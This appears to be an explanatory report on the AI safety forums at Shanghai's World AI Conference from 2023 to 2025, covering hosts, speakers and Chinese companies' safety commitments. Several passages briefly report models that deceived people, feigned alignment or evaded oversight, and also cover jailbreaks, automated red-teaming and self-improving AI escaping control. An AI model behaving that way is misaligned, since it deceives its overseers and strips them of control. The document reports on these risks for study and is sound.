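# AI safety forums and Western safety researchers at Shanghai's World AI Conference

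## What is the World AI Conference, and where do its safety forums fit?

The World AI Conference (WAIC) has taken place in Shanghai every year since 2018. Chinese ministries and the city government host the event, which combines an artificial intelligence trade fair with talks and, since 2024, a meeting of government ministers. Most of the programme concerns products, industry and applied research, but since 2023 some sessions have dealt with the severe risks of advanced AI. These sessions have drawn several of the best-known Western AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics; Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize; and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. How significant a warning given at WAIC is depends a good deal on which session it was given in, who invited the speaker and who reported it.

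### Hosts, operator and scale

The State Council, China's cabinet, approved the conference, and ten bodies jointly host it. *2026 世界人工智能大会公开招标文件* (Xuhui District New Industrialization Promotion Office, 2026), a call for bids to run one district's venue, lists all ten. Four are the ministries of Foreign Affairs, Industry and Information Technology, Education, and Science and Technology. The other six are the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC, the state planning agency), the commission that supervises state-owned companies, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator), the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the China Association for Science and Technology, and the Shanghai government.

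The Foreign Ministry joined the conference late. It was not among the eight hosts that the Shanghai Municipal Government (2023) named when presenting that year's event to the press. By July 2025 the event had a second title, "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance", and the ministry's coordinator for AI affairs sat on the panel at the city's briefing, according to the Information Office of Shanghai Municipality's *Press Release for Media Briefing of the Shanghai Municipal Government* (2025). In both years, however, the head of Shanghai's commission for economy and informatization, the city's industry department, presented the plans.

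That department's interest is visible in the exhibition. The World AI Conference (2021) reported 324 exhibitors on 40,000 square metres that year. Xinhua's *Shanghai enters "AI moment" with upcoming 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) reported that the organisers expected more than 1,100 exhibitors on over 100,000 square metres in 2026. China Daily's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026) gave a closing tally of 20.36 billion yuan (about $3 billion) in intended purchases, a quarter more than the year before, and over 400,000 visitors on site. The organisers chose to publicise intended purchases, which are not completed sales.

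The conference's diplomatic role is more recent. Premier Li Qiang, China's second-ranked official, spoke there in 2024 and 2025. Nobody of his rank had come before 2024, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025), a newsletter issue on the 2025 event. President Xi Jinping spoke in 2026, the year China launched the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) at the conference. In 2025, ministers and other representatives from more than 30 countries and international organisations met alongside the talks. Prominent guests also get private audiences. Two days before the 2025 opening, Shanghai's Party Secretary, Chen Jining, received Hinton and other invited experts, and the city publicised the meeting in Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025). The organisers have been open about wanting such attention. *关于 2023 世界人工智能大会情况介绍* (2023), an introduction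 to the 2023 event, lists showing the world "Chinese wisdom" and "Shanghai solutions" as one of its purposes.

Donghao Lansheng, a state-owned exhibitions company, handles the practical work of running WAIC. It told shareholders that it had set up a wholly owned subsidiary for this purpose in 2024 (Donghao Lansheng, 2025), and its board later wrote of strengthening the company's competitiveness as a state-owned enterprise (Donghao Lansheng, 2026).

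### Session ranks and who controls them

The conference arranges its sessions in tiers, a structure that predates its safety sessions. In 2021 the programme consisted of an opening and a closing ceremony, two plenaries, 11 theme forums and nearly 100 others. In 2023 the organisers summarised the structure as "1+1+2+10+N", in which N stood for an open-ended number of forums run by companies, universities and associations.

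The opening ceremony ranks highest, and the Main Forum comes directly after it. Concordia AI describes the Main Forum as effectively an extension of the ceremony, with political backing from several ministries. The city's 2023 briefing lists hosts and star guests but not who picks the speakers. Presumably the ministries and the city have the final say at this level and would not give the stage to someone whose message embarrassed them. Zheng Nanning, a former university president who had briefed the Politburo (the Party's 24 most senior leaders) on AI in April 2025, used a slide in his Main Forum talk that year to warn about AI that improves itself. The warning therefore shows at least that the hosts found the subject acceptable, but not that they agreed with him.

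The next level down is the plenaries, of which there were two in 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the government of Xuhui District and an academic alliance organised the Scientific Frontiers plenary. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) organised the Development and Safety plenary, which Concordia AI counts as the first WAIC main forum or plenary to focus explicitly on AI safety. The three flagship sessions of 2024 covered global AI governance, industrial development and scientific frontiers. Public money pays for at least some of the staging. Xuhui's 2026 call for bids, with a ceiling of 19.7 million yuan, covers the stage, lighting and guest reception for the Science Frontiers forum. It also covers business-class flights or first-class rail seats, with an assistant each, for a meeting of about 70 people of the city's strategic advisory committee.

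Below the plenaries, WAIC has side forums, more than 100 of them in 2025, which are largely controlled by their hosts. A Chinese Academy of Sciences programme form (2026) for a half-day forum on AI in materials science lists a host, four organising institutes, a chair and guests, and names the office of the WAIC organising committee only as "guiding unit". I-AIIG's *2026 WAIC From Consensus to Action* (2026) describes the same arrangement for a session on global governance. The committee's office "guided" the session, a Tsinghua University institute and two partners organised it, Huawei was co-organiser, and several United Nations bodies supported it. It is unclear from either announcement what guiding involves, or whether it includes vetting speakers.

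A host can also pay for a place on the programme. In June 2026 the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE) arranged to pay 400,000 yuan, about $59,000, for a half-day forum with exhibition space, publicity, tickets and a year of video replay. The price appears in SUFE's *单一来源采购专家论证意见表* (2026), a reviewer's opinion on whether the university could skip competitive bidding. A second reviewer for SUFE concluded that it could, because the Donghao Lansheng subsidiary held the conference's authorisation and nobody else could lawfully supply the package. One university's purchase does not establish that every host pays, and the hosts of the safety forums may have got their slots differently. Still, a side forum on catastrophic risk is mainly evidence that its host cares about the subject. The Chinese government has allowed the forum, which does not mean it endorses it.

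WAIC documents also vary in authority. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of 2025 contains detailed safety proposals, but, as Concordia AI pointed out, it was issued under WAIC's name and not directly by the central government, and no agency has publicly taken charge of carrying it out. Some of the most important meetings, including the scientists' dialogue that produced the Shanghai Consensus in July 2025, were held outside the conference programme while the relevant people were in town.

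### The bodies behind the safety sessions

Five organisations account for much of what happens at WAIC on severe AI risk.

The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute, directed by Zhou Bowen, that builds its own models and studies their safety. It co-organises a plenary, where in 2025 it presented the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework (the Framework), which it wrote with Concordia AI.

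The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a state think tank attached to the industry ministry. It tests AI models, drafts standards and maintains a set of voluntary safety commitments that Chinese companies have signed. Because CAICT influences rules, statements by its head, Yu Xiaohui, deserve more attention than most.

Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), under its dean Xue Lan, runs its own WAIC forum. It is a university body, but Chinese universities are close to the state. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, note that university presidents are generally Party officials, that academics often bring policy ideas to the leadership, and that Xue is an important outside adviser to the State Council.

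CnAISDA introduced itself in February 2025, on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris, as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain, the United States and others had set up. The British and American institutes are government offices that test models, whereas CnAISDA is a coalition of existing institutions, including CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua. Singer and colleagues found that its main function was to represent China abroad and advise the government, and saw little sign that it would test models itself. Its listed telephone number and address are Tsinghua's. Its leaders had credibly claimed government support, but Singer and colleagues still found the exact relationship unclear in June 2025. A month later Huo Fupeng, who directs a centre at the NDRC, told the safety plenary that several institutions had founded CnAISDA "with the support of the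 government", which Concordia AI reported as the first public confirmation by an official.

Concordia AI works on AI safety in China and internationally. It hosts the AI Safety and Governance Forum at WAIC and publishes the newsletter *AI Safety in China*. Its funding and legal form are less clear than those of the state bodies it works with.

These organisations overlap heavily. Xue Lan, who leads the Tsinghua institute, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, are both leading figures in CnAISDA. Yao spoke at the Tsinghua forum in 2024 and at both the Main Forum and the safety plenary in 2025. Counting sessions to measure support for AI safety would therefore count the same few people several times.

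### Frontier risk, and the two senses of "safety"

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The safety sessions covered here concern catastrophic harm from AI, mainly in two forms. Governments also worry about other harms, such as privacy violations, bias and fake images.

The first is loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Singer and colleagues call the evidence for catastrophic risks inconclusive but growing, and cite developers' own reports of models that deceived people to reach a goal, feigned agreement with human values or evaded oversight. The second is CBRN misuse, in which people use AI to help make or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Even a perfectly obedient model could increase this danger, because it comes from the people using the model.

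A red line is a limit that developers or states agree an AI system must not reach. Some red lines prohibit behaviours, such as a system copying itself without permission, and others prohibit capabilities, such as being able to guide an amateur to a working pathogen. The Framework uses the term more narrowly, for the threshold at which a risk becomes unacceptable, and sets a "yellow line" below it as an early warning.

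The Chinese word for "safety", *anquan* (安全), also means "security" in a broad sense that includes protecting data and networks and controlling what a model may say. Translators have to choose one word or use both, as in the English title of the 2025 company pledges, the "China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework". According to Singer and colleagues, the tests run by CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a Beijing institute range from checks for output that China considers harmful to its national image to checks on whether a model could advise users on making dangerous chemicals. Both kinds of test count as *anquan*, but only the second would interest Hinton.

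CnAISDA's English name puts safety before development, but its Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, puts development first. When Chen Jining told Hinton's group that Shanghai was "coordinating development with safety", he could have been referring to censorship rules as easily as to AI systems escaping human control. It is therefore hard to tell what an official means by "safety" unless he names a specific danger, as Yu Xiaohui did in 2025 with CBRN weapons.

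### How many safety forums there are

Concordia AI went through the WAIC programmes and found 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Shine's *Forum highlights challenges and solutions for global AI governance* (2024), a local press report from the conference's opening day, put the 2024 figure at ten.

The two counts use different categories. Shine counted forums on "AI ethics and governance", giving as examples AI for good, legislation, intellectual property, safety and value alignment, and the use of AI in social administration. Concordia AI counted forums on "safety and governance", classifying them itself after the event. It did not publish the list with its count, so readers can't check the borderline cases from the newsletter alone. A session on copyright could qualify under either heading, and neither count shows how many forums dealt with loss of control or CBRN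 misuse.

According to Concordia AI's own figures, safety and governance together made up fewer than one in six forums in 2025, and the total barely changed from the year before. Safety did get a more prominent place in 2025, when it gained a plenary.

### Who wrote the record

Concordia AI hosts some of these forums and is the main source of English-language reporting on them. It also co-wrote the Framework, and its chief executive, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai Consensus. Its newsletter is careful. The 2025 issue calls the companies' disclosures about their safety practices "relatively generic" and the significance of the ministerial meeting unclear. Its reports of who spoke, in which session and on what subject can mostly be checked against agendas and recordings. Its judgements of an event's significance need support from other sources because it is an interested party, and so do some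 of its factual claims. For example, the full text of Li Qiang's 2025 speech was never published, and the claim that it went deeper into safety than the official summary comes from Concordia AI, whose staff were in the hall.

The other sources have interests of their own. Xinhua, China Daily and the city government are part of the state that hosts the conference, and readouts of private meetings (official summaries by one of the parties) leave out most of the conversation. The organisers also restrict which independent reporters can attend. For 2025 they admitted Chinese journalists only with a state-issued press card, and foreign journalists only with a resident press card or a journalist's visa, according to World AI Conference's *2025世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议记者报名通道开启* (2025).

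Singer and colleagues come closest to an outside view, drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Party documents. Their publisher, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, is not wholly an outsider either, since it co-hosted a workshop on AI crises with Concordia AI beside the 2025 conference. Singer's team was still less positive than the organisers. They thought the government backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a seat in global discussions, and that the government's immediate priority remained growth.

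## What was discussed at the safety forums from 2023 to 2025?

The 2023 conference opened on 6 July, seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the organisers focused it on large language models and the content they generate. CGTN's *Multiple forums on AI governance held during WAIC* (2023) noted that several forums dealt with regulating AI and preventing its risks. Going by the press coverage, the speakers at those forums were mostly worried about harms that existing products could cause, such as copyright infringement, leaks of confidential data, fake images and biased or forbidden output. Severe risks from frontier AI hardly came up, but they became the main subject of a side forum in 2024 and of a plenary in 2025.

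### 2023: ethics, content and "trustworthy AI"

China Daily's *Ethical governance of AI urged at WAIC* (2023) reports that Shahbaz Khan, director of UNESCO's East Asia office, told the conference on 7 July that AI raised ethical challenges needing immediate attention. The article's concrete examples came from other speakers. Wang Liming, a professor at Renmin University, thought infringement was the biggest problem with generative AI because it is hard to say who has infringed and who should be liable. He considered existing Chinese law good enough for the moment but expected the country to need compliance standards, and perhaps a special law, before long. The chairman of a large construction company worried about leaks of confidential data, which he said could be fatal to a business.

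On the same day, CAICT's ethics research centre responded by publishing a draft "self-regulatory convention" on the ethics of generative AI and inviting companies, universities and research institutes to join. It also set up a community of more than a dozen technology companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, to share a platform for language models and reduce "potential governance risks", according to Shine's *Experts call for ethically responsible AI solutions* (2023).

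The most technical safety work came from Ant Group, the company behind the Alipay payment app. At a forum on trustworthy AI, Ant and Tsinghua University presented a testing platform called 蚁鉴2.0 (Yijian 2.0). 环球网's *蚂蚁集团发布AI安全检测平台“蚁鉴2.0” 可实现用生成式能力检测生成式模型* (2023) describes how the platform uses one generative model to attack another. It simulates the methods of online criminals, automatically writes a very large set of questions meant to draw out bad answers, and produces a report that developers can use to repair the model. A second tool scores how well a system's decisions can be explained, using more than 20 indicators such as completeness, accuracy and stability. Ant made the tools free to developers worldwide.

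Safety researchers use much the same method, automated attack by another model, to look for severe risks. Ant instead tested for problems with data security, content and ethics, giving privacy, ideology, crime and discrimination as examples. "Ideology" here presumably covers speech that Chinese regulators forbid, which falls under the broad sense of *anquan* discussed earlier. Ant's examples did not include models that help with weapons or deceive their developers.

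He Jifeng, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, gave the forum a similar definition of trustworthy AI: secure data, systems whose behaviour someone is accountable for, explainable algorithms, a reliable network environment, and respect for law and ethics. Ant, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Wuhan University then launched an initiative on trustworthy generated content, which dozens of organisations joined. The initiative proposed international cooperation on the economic, security, privacy and data problems that AI might cause.

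Tongji University published ethical guidelines and a risk assessment for "ChatGPT-style" models at its own forum, according to Shine's *Ethical guidelines, risk assessment on AI released at WAIC* (2023). The university and Baidu also released a paper on legal responsibility for harm caused by driverless cars. Gabriela Ramos, then UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, warned the forum by video that biased data could lead AI systems to reproduce discrimination and further marginalize women and under-represented groups. She also raised the issue of language models' carbon emissions.

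Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, spoke by video at the 2023 opening ceremony. He said AI might bring a very positive future but that there was "some chance of a negative future", which people should do everything possible to prevent, and that regulation would be key. *WAIC 2023 gets underway in Shanghai* (He, 2023), a China Daily report, includes no explanation from Musk of how AI might lead to a negative future. He had signed an open letter that March asking laboratories to pause their largest AI experiments, so he was probably worried about more than copyright. He also predicted fully autonomous driving by the end of the year and praised Chinese engineering talent.

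Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a Turing Award winner, discussed ethics and governance with Yu Kai, the founder of the chip company Horizon Robotics. China Daily's *Future of AI takes centerstage at WAIC 2023* (2023) reports that LeCun stressed the importance of open-source platforms for making AI safe and practical, but does not give his reasons. Elsewhere he has argued that many people can inspect and improve an open model, and that closed systems would leave a few companies in control of the technology. His argument is a reasonable answer to bias and hidden faults but is weaker against CBRN misuse, because a developer cannot recall a model once anyone can download it, and a user can remove its safeguards.

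The only documented warning about AI's long-term dangers at WAIC in 2023 is a few sentences from Musk. The coverage describes no forum on loss of control, CBRN misuse or any other severe risk from frontier AI, though reporters wrote up only part of a large programme, and a speaker may have raised these risks in a session they didn't cover.

### July 2024: research and testing

Concordia AI hosted the Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum on 5 July 2024, the day after Premier Li Qiang opened that year's conference. Concordia AI (2024) published a long summary and posted recordings of the speeches online. It also chose the speakers, most of whom already worked on AI safety or governance. None of those named in the summary worked for a Chinese AI company at the time, although the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which builds its own models, sent several people. Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general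 of the city government, opened the forum by promising that Shanghai would explore testing large models and support safety researchers.

In the first talk on research, Bengio presented the interim version of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, whose writing he led, and pointed out the shortcomings of current methods for reducing AI risks. He called for international cooperation, risk thresholds (levels of danger agreed in advance), early warning mechanisms, and investment in AI that is "safe by design", meaning that safety is built into a system rather than added after training.

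Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, explained one of those shortcomings. Developers align a model by training it to follow their intentions and refuse harmful requests, but an attacker can often get around this training with a carefully worded input. Song described newer techniques called representation control and activation steering, in which researchers find the pattern of activity inside a model that goes with a trait such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken that pattern while the model runs. This controls behaviour more directly than further training does, but it doesn't prove that the model will behave as intended. Song therefore also argued for systems with mathematical proof that certain failures cannot happen.

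Two senior Chinese scientists surveyed AI risks more broadly. Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen, spoke on the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most intellectual tasks. He divided them into technical weaknesses, dangers that come with further progress, and ethical problems in how people use the technology. His remedies included technical standards and better methods for understanding what happens inside a model. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who now heads an AI institute at Tsinghua, listed loss of control, misuse, problems with AI in robots, and existential risk from AGI. He called for clear red lines on how AI is developed and used.

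The panel that followed agreed that existing alignment techniques cannot ensure that models are safe. Song was joined by three researchers from Chinese institutions, Shao Jing of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Yang Yaodong of Peking University and Zhang Zhuosheng of Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers have a professional interest in saying that their field needs more research, but Shao led the team responsible for the safety of her laboratory's large models and was describing the limits of methods that her own field relies on.

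Their main concerns varied more. Yang was concerned about systems that copy or improve themselves without human involvement. Song worried about AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, and wanted ways to notice early when an agent pursuing a harmless goal adopts a dangerous subgoal, such as gaining power. Zhang wanted to detect harmful behaviour by looking inside the model while an agent works in an open environment. Shao expected the risks to grow in particular fields, such as scientific research.

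The forum's next theme was testing, on which a lot depends if alignment is unreliable. Chris Meserole, executive director of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, recommended five practices. Testers should allow for small changes in a question changing the answer, and think carefully about how much of a test to make public. They should examine the whole system, including any tools connected to the model, and try both ordinary and hostile uses. Finally, they should measure marginal risk, the danger an AI system adds beyond what people could already do, for example with a web search. This matters a great deal for CBRN misuse, since a model that repeats a textbook gives a would-be attacker little that he could not already find.

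Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI research institute, introduced the institute's AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests for models. He said it helped assess red lines in developing and using AI and also covered societal ethics. CAICT was therefore testing for some of the content problems discussed at the 2023 forums as well as the newer concerns. Qiao Yu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory described work on systems of interacting AI agents and on models that handle both images and text. His laboratory was also helping a Chinese industry association write a standard for safety evaluations of generative AI.

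Like the alignment researchers, the testers were pessimistic about their own tools. Participants recognised that existing evaluations were insufficient and ad hoc, and Qiao said that understanding of the risks of large models remained limited. Wei argued that independent testers act as a bridge and provide a public good that lowers safety costs for companies. CAICT is one of those testers, so he had an interest in making this argument. Meserole and Qiao both wanted international cooperation on testing. Meserole asked for a "shared vocabulary", so that terms such as red-teaming (attacking a system deliberately to find its weaknesses) would mean the same thing in different countries.

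### July 2024: regulation and spending on safety

The sharpest contrast at the forum was over how governments should regulate AI. Under a risk-based approach, which the European Union follows in its AI Act, developers and users have more duties the more dangerous the system is. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law who also sat on the UN's advisory body on AI, pointed out limitations in this approach and said China was pursuing a "value-based" strategy instead. She said regulators should separate immediate risks from uncertain future ones and assess both short-term and long-term needs, including safe development, AI services, and infrastructure.

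Concordia AI recorded no direct reply to Zhang Linghan, but other speakers had made proposals that are hard to reconcile with her position. Bengio wanted risk thresholds and Zhang Ya-Qin wanted tiered governance, both of which assume that someone can measure how dangerous a system is. The testing panel had just agreed that evaluations were ad hoc, which gives some support to doubts that regulators can sort systems by risk. One weakness of Zhang Linghan's approach is that it does not specify when a developer should stop training or withhold a model, as thresholds are meant to do.

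She also called China a "leading follower" in AI and said its rules therefore had to help the technology develop while settling who is legally responsible for harm. She wanted the national AI law that China was then preparing to be a "calling card" that would explain its model of governance to other countries.

The foreign speakers also held differing views. Gaël Varoquaux of Inria, France's computer science institute, presented the work of the French government's AI commission on misinformation, privacy leaks, bias and the concentration of power in the AI industry. These concerns were closer to those of 2023 than to Bengio's. Mark Nitzberg, who runs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, described American policy as an attempt to help the industry grow while protecting the public. He disputed that regulation must slow innovation, and distinguished red lines, which let other work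 continue, from a pause in AI development. Ruimin He, Singapore's chief AI officer, likewise warned policymakers against false choices between innovation and regulation.

Speakers also proposed very different amounts of safety work. Zhang Ya-Qin suggested that 10% of AI research and development should go to safety and security. Ji Weidong, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, supported spending one-third. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented its 45-degree law, under which capability and safety advance at roughly the same rate.

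Ji wanted more than three times Zhang's share. None of the three was recorded as saying what companies spent at the time or how they would decide which work counts as safety. The second omission is serious because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so a company that counts this work as safety could reach 10% without changing anything. The one-to-one ratio compares the progress of safety measures with that of capabilities and doesn't set a budget, so a laboratory that follows it would still have to work out the cost.

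### July 2024: international cooperation

Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua discussed relations between the United States and China, whose governments had held their first talks on AI two months earlier. Both acknowledged that the two sides may have come to those talks with different expectations. Cuéllar thought both countries would gain from sharing best practices on safety and evaluation. Xue said China was willing to work with every country on AI safety and wanted a place in global discussions. Both saw value in meetings of experts outside official channels, such as this one.

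Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposed that governments agree on international safety standards and then create a reporting regime that gives countries a reason to adopt them. Several institutions would share the remaining work, since no single body could meet every goal. He noted that not all AI governance needs international rules. Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposed a framework convention, in which states would first agree to general principles and a process, then negotiate separate protocols on specific problems, as they have done on climate change. He warned that people were probably underestimating how fast AI would develop.

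Matt Sheehan of Carnegie doubted that national leaders could agree soon and preferred "safety in parallel", starting with exchanges between experts. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for red lines and discussed the dangers of AI that evolves by itself. He wanted the UN to create a central AI office like the European Union's.

Irene Solaiman, then head of global policy at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, made a fuller case for openness than LeCun was reported to have made the year before. She said transparency improves the datasets that safety work depends on and lets other scientists review results. Her argument is strongest for research, because outsiders can't verify a developer's safety claims if the developer shows them nothing.

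### July 2025: a plenary on safety

CnAISDA ran the three-hour Development and Safety plenary on the afternoon of 26 July 2025. The state broadcaster's live stream notice, CGTN's *Live* (2025), gave the theme in English as "AI Development and Security", since *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security". Secrss (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site, counted four Turing Award winners (Hinton, Bengio, Andrew Yao and David Patterson) and more than 20 other leading experts from China and abroad.

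A month before, Singer and colleagues (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) had written that the conference would be an early test of CnAISDA's influence inside China, based on how seriously top leaders engaged with frontier safety and whether concrete commitments followed. Top leaders' engagement was modest. Li Qiang spoke at the opening ceremony, and the officials who addressed the plenary were Shanghai's executive vice mayor, Wu Wei, and Huo Fupeng of the state planning agency. Wu called AI safety a shared challenge that needed a coordinated global response. Huo asked for international work on frontier safety research, standards and policy, and cited the 45-degree law as a leading Chinese example.

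Yu Xiaohui of CAICT gave the most specific warning by a Chinese speaker. He called the rapid development of AI a "double-edged sword" and said advanced systems carried a risk of CBRN misuse. If his institute takes that risk seriously, the tests that Chinese companies face could include it, which would affect practice more directly than a professor's speech.

Concordia AI drew attention to Yu's warning about weapons. The account of the afternoon published by Secrss mentions that he took part in a discussion and in launching the company commitments, but omits his remarks about weapons. Concordia AI pointed readers to a full recording, so they don't have to rely on its word alone. It is harder to judge how much the warning reflects CAICT's priorities.

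Panels covered subjects that the 2024 side forum had barely touched, including technical verification (ways to check whether another country or company is keeping an AI agreement) and the risk that many AI agents acting at once could disrupt a whole system. AI Frontiers' commentary *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) conceded that these discussions were "only words" but said that many people in the audience were probably hearing the ideas for the first time. It also noted that CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget, so any follow-up would fall to its member institutions. Hinton's and Bengio's speeches at the conference also dealt with frontier risks.

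### The company commitments

The plenary also produced the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework. CAICT's industry alliance had published the original version in December 2024 with 17 signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, summarises the original as encouraging the industry to regulate itself. Signatories promised to set up safety teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent and support safety research. CAICT had also asked for self-regulation at the 2023 conference, but this time companies signed a list of commitments.

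Yu launched the revised text together with representatives of Tsinghua, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CCID, a second think tank under the industry ministry.

| Commitment | December 2024 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5: safety teams, safety testing, data security, infrastructure security, model transparency | Included | Unchanged |
| 6: frontier safety | Advance frontier safety research, with agents and AI in robots named | Prevent risks "in frontier fields" and better assess abuse in high-risk scenarios, with no technology named |
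| 7: international engagement | None | Take part in global dialogues and exchange practices for finding, assessing and reducing risks |
| Companies listed | 17 | 22 |

The sixth commitment became both broader and vaguer. Under the old wording, a company had to support research. It now also has to prevent risks and assess abuse, duties that apply to its own products. But nobody defined the frontier risks or the high-risk scenarios, and the new wording no longer mentions agents, one of the few concrete terms. A company could reasonably read "high-risk scenarios" as weapons development or as online fraud. The drafters could have named CBRN weapons, as Yu had in the same session.

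The seventh commitment is easy to keep, because a company can meet it by sending someone to a conference.

The five new companies were the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the cybersecurity firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. None is among China's leading developers of general-purpose models, so adding them did little to extend coverage of frontier AI. Concordia AI reached a total of 22 by adding the five to the original 17. However, AI Frontiers noted that DeepSeek, one of the 17, was absent from the second round, so it is uncertain whether all 22 endorsed the new text.

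AI Frontiers described the Chinese commitments as closely mirroring those that developers from several countries made at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the 2025 changes as slight. However, the Seoul signatories promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The seven headings in the published summaries of the Chinese commitments include no equivalent promise to hold a model back.

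In March 2025, CAICT had also started collecting examples of how companies were carrying out the original six commitments, and its new website summarised 43 common practices. Concordia AI found them generic, with little detail about any single company. According to Secrss, CAICT said it would promote the commitments through further disclosure and testing. The testing would matter more, since an outside test could contradict a company's own account.

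In the commitments' opening lines, which 汪 (2025) reprinted for the technology site IT之家, members of CnAISDA present industry self-discipline as a way to use a high level of safety to protect "high-quality development", the Party's standard phrase for its economic goals.

### Zheng Nanning on AI that improves itself

On the same day, Zheng Nanning gave the warning about self-improving AI mentioned in the previous section, during a Main Forum talk on the change from "model-driven" to "intent-driven" AI. By "intent-driven" he meant systems that understand a goal, plan how to reach it, reason about cause and effect, and deal with other AI agents. He devoted one slide to safety and governance.

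Zheng started from the claim that AI already shows some ability to improve itself. He expected a system in charge of its own training to develop faster, and he thought it could then "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". The reasoning is that a system which gets better at training AI can train a still better successor, so each round may come sooner than the last and leave people less time to check the result. But the rounds might slow down if each improvement is harder to find than the one before, or if computing power runs short. Concordia AI did not record whether Zheng addressed this objection.

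He then said that companies and countries that deploy AI quickly may gain a temporary strategic advantage, but that the haste would probably make systems harder to explain and weaken human oversight. The remark was pointed, since the event's hosts were counting exhibitors and purchase deals.

Yang Yaodong and Zeng Yi had already raised self-improving AI at WAIC's 2024 side forum, but according to Concordia AI, Zheng had not spoken publicly on frontier safety before. It is unclear whether he gave the Politburo the same warning at his April briefing, because nobody has published what he said there about safety. One slide in a long talk is also weak evidence of how much the issue matters to him.

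### Concordia AI's 2025 forum and the rest of the programme

Concordia AI hosted its AI Safety and Governance Forum again in 2025. In its newsletter's special edition on the conference, it reported only that the forum had taken place, mentioned a brief Chinese summary on WeChat, and promised a full account with recordings later. The newsletter therefore doesn't show whether the 2024 disagreements over safety spending and thresholds had narrowed.

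Concordia AI's publications at the conference are better documented. They included *The State of AI Safety in China (2025)*, a similar report on Singapore, and a study, done with a biosafety centre at Tianjin University, of the benefits and dangers of using AI in the life sciences. 人民日报 (2025), the Communist Party's main newspaper, listed a Chinese-language panorama of AI safety in China among the conference's results and described it as a guide to preventing risks. This was almost certainly the first of Concordia AI's reports. The listing is modest recognition, but the newspaper had no stake in Concordia AI's success.

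The newspaper gave the same status to a map of AI rules in 152 countries. A forum co-hosted by Zhang Linghan's university launched the map on 27 July, together with a platform for research on regulation, according to China Daily's *Conference emphasizes need to bolster cross-border AI governance* (2025).

### What changed over the three years

Events outside WAIC contributed to the change there. Between the 2023 and 2024 conferences, China published its Global AI Governance Initiative and signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries and the European Union recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. Zhuang Mudi, a Shanghai official, cited both when he opened the 2024 forum. The forums alone therefore probably did not win official support for discussing frontier risk, but they did give Chinese scientists a place to discuss it with foreign colleagues.

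CAICT is the best participant to follow over time because it took part in all three years. In 2023 it was drafting an ethics convention for generative AI. In 2024 Wei Kai presented tests that touched on red lines, and in 2025 his superior warned about nuclear and biological weapons in a plenary. But CAICT was still asking companies for voluntary promises in 2025, as it had in 2023, though it now asked more companies and had a website to record the promises.

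The subjects of 2023 also remained under discussion. On 27 July 2025, the day after the safety plenary, Xue Lan's institute at Tsinghua held its own forum on sharing the benefits of AI fairly and governing it across borders (Tsinghua AIIG, *Forum on "Global Development and Governance of Artificial Intelligence"*, 2025). Risk prevention was on the agenda of the ministers' meeting in 2025, as it had been in 2024, but Concordia AI found that the official readout emphasised closing the gap between countries that have advanced AI and those that do not.

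## What did Hinton and other Western researchers say in Shanghai in 2025?

Geoffrey Hinton gave the opening keynote of the Main Forum on 26 July 2025, a few hours before the safety plenary. He was 77, and this seems to have been his first visit to China. His lecture, "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?", largely repeated the argument he had already presented under that title in Toronto, at MIT and in Bristol.

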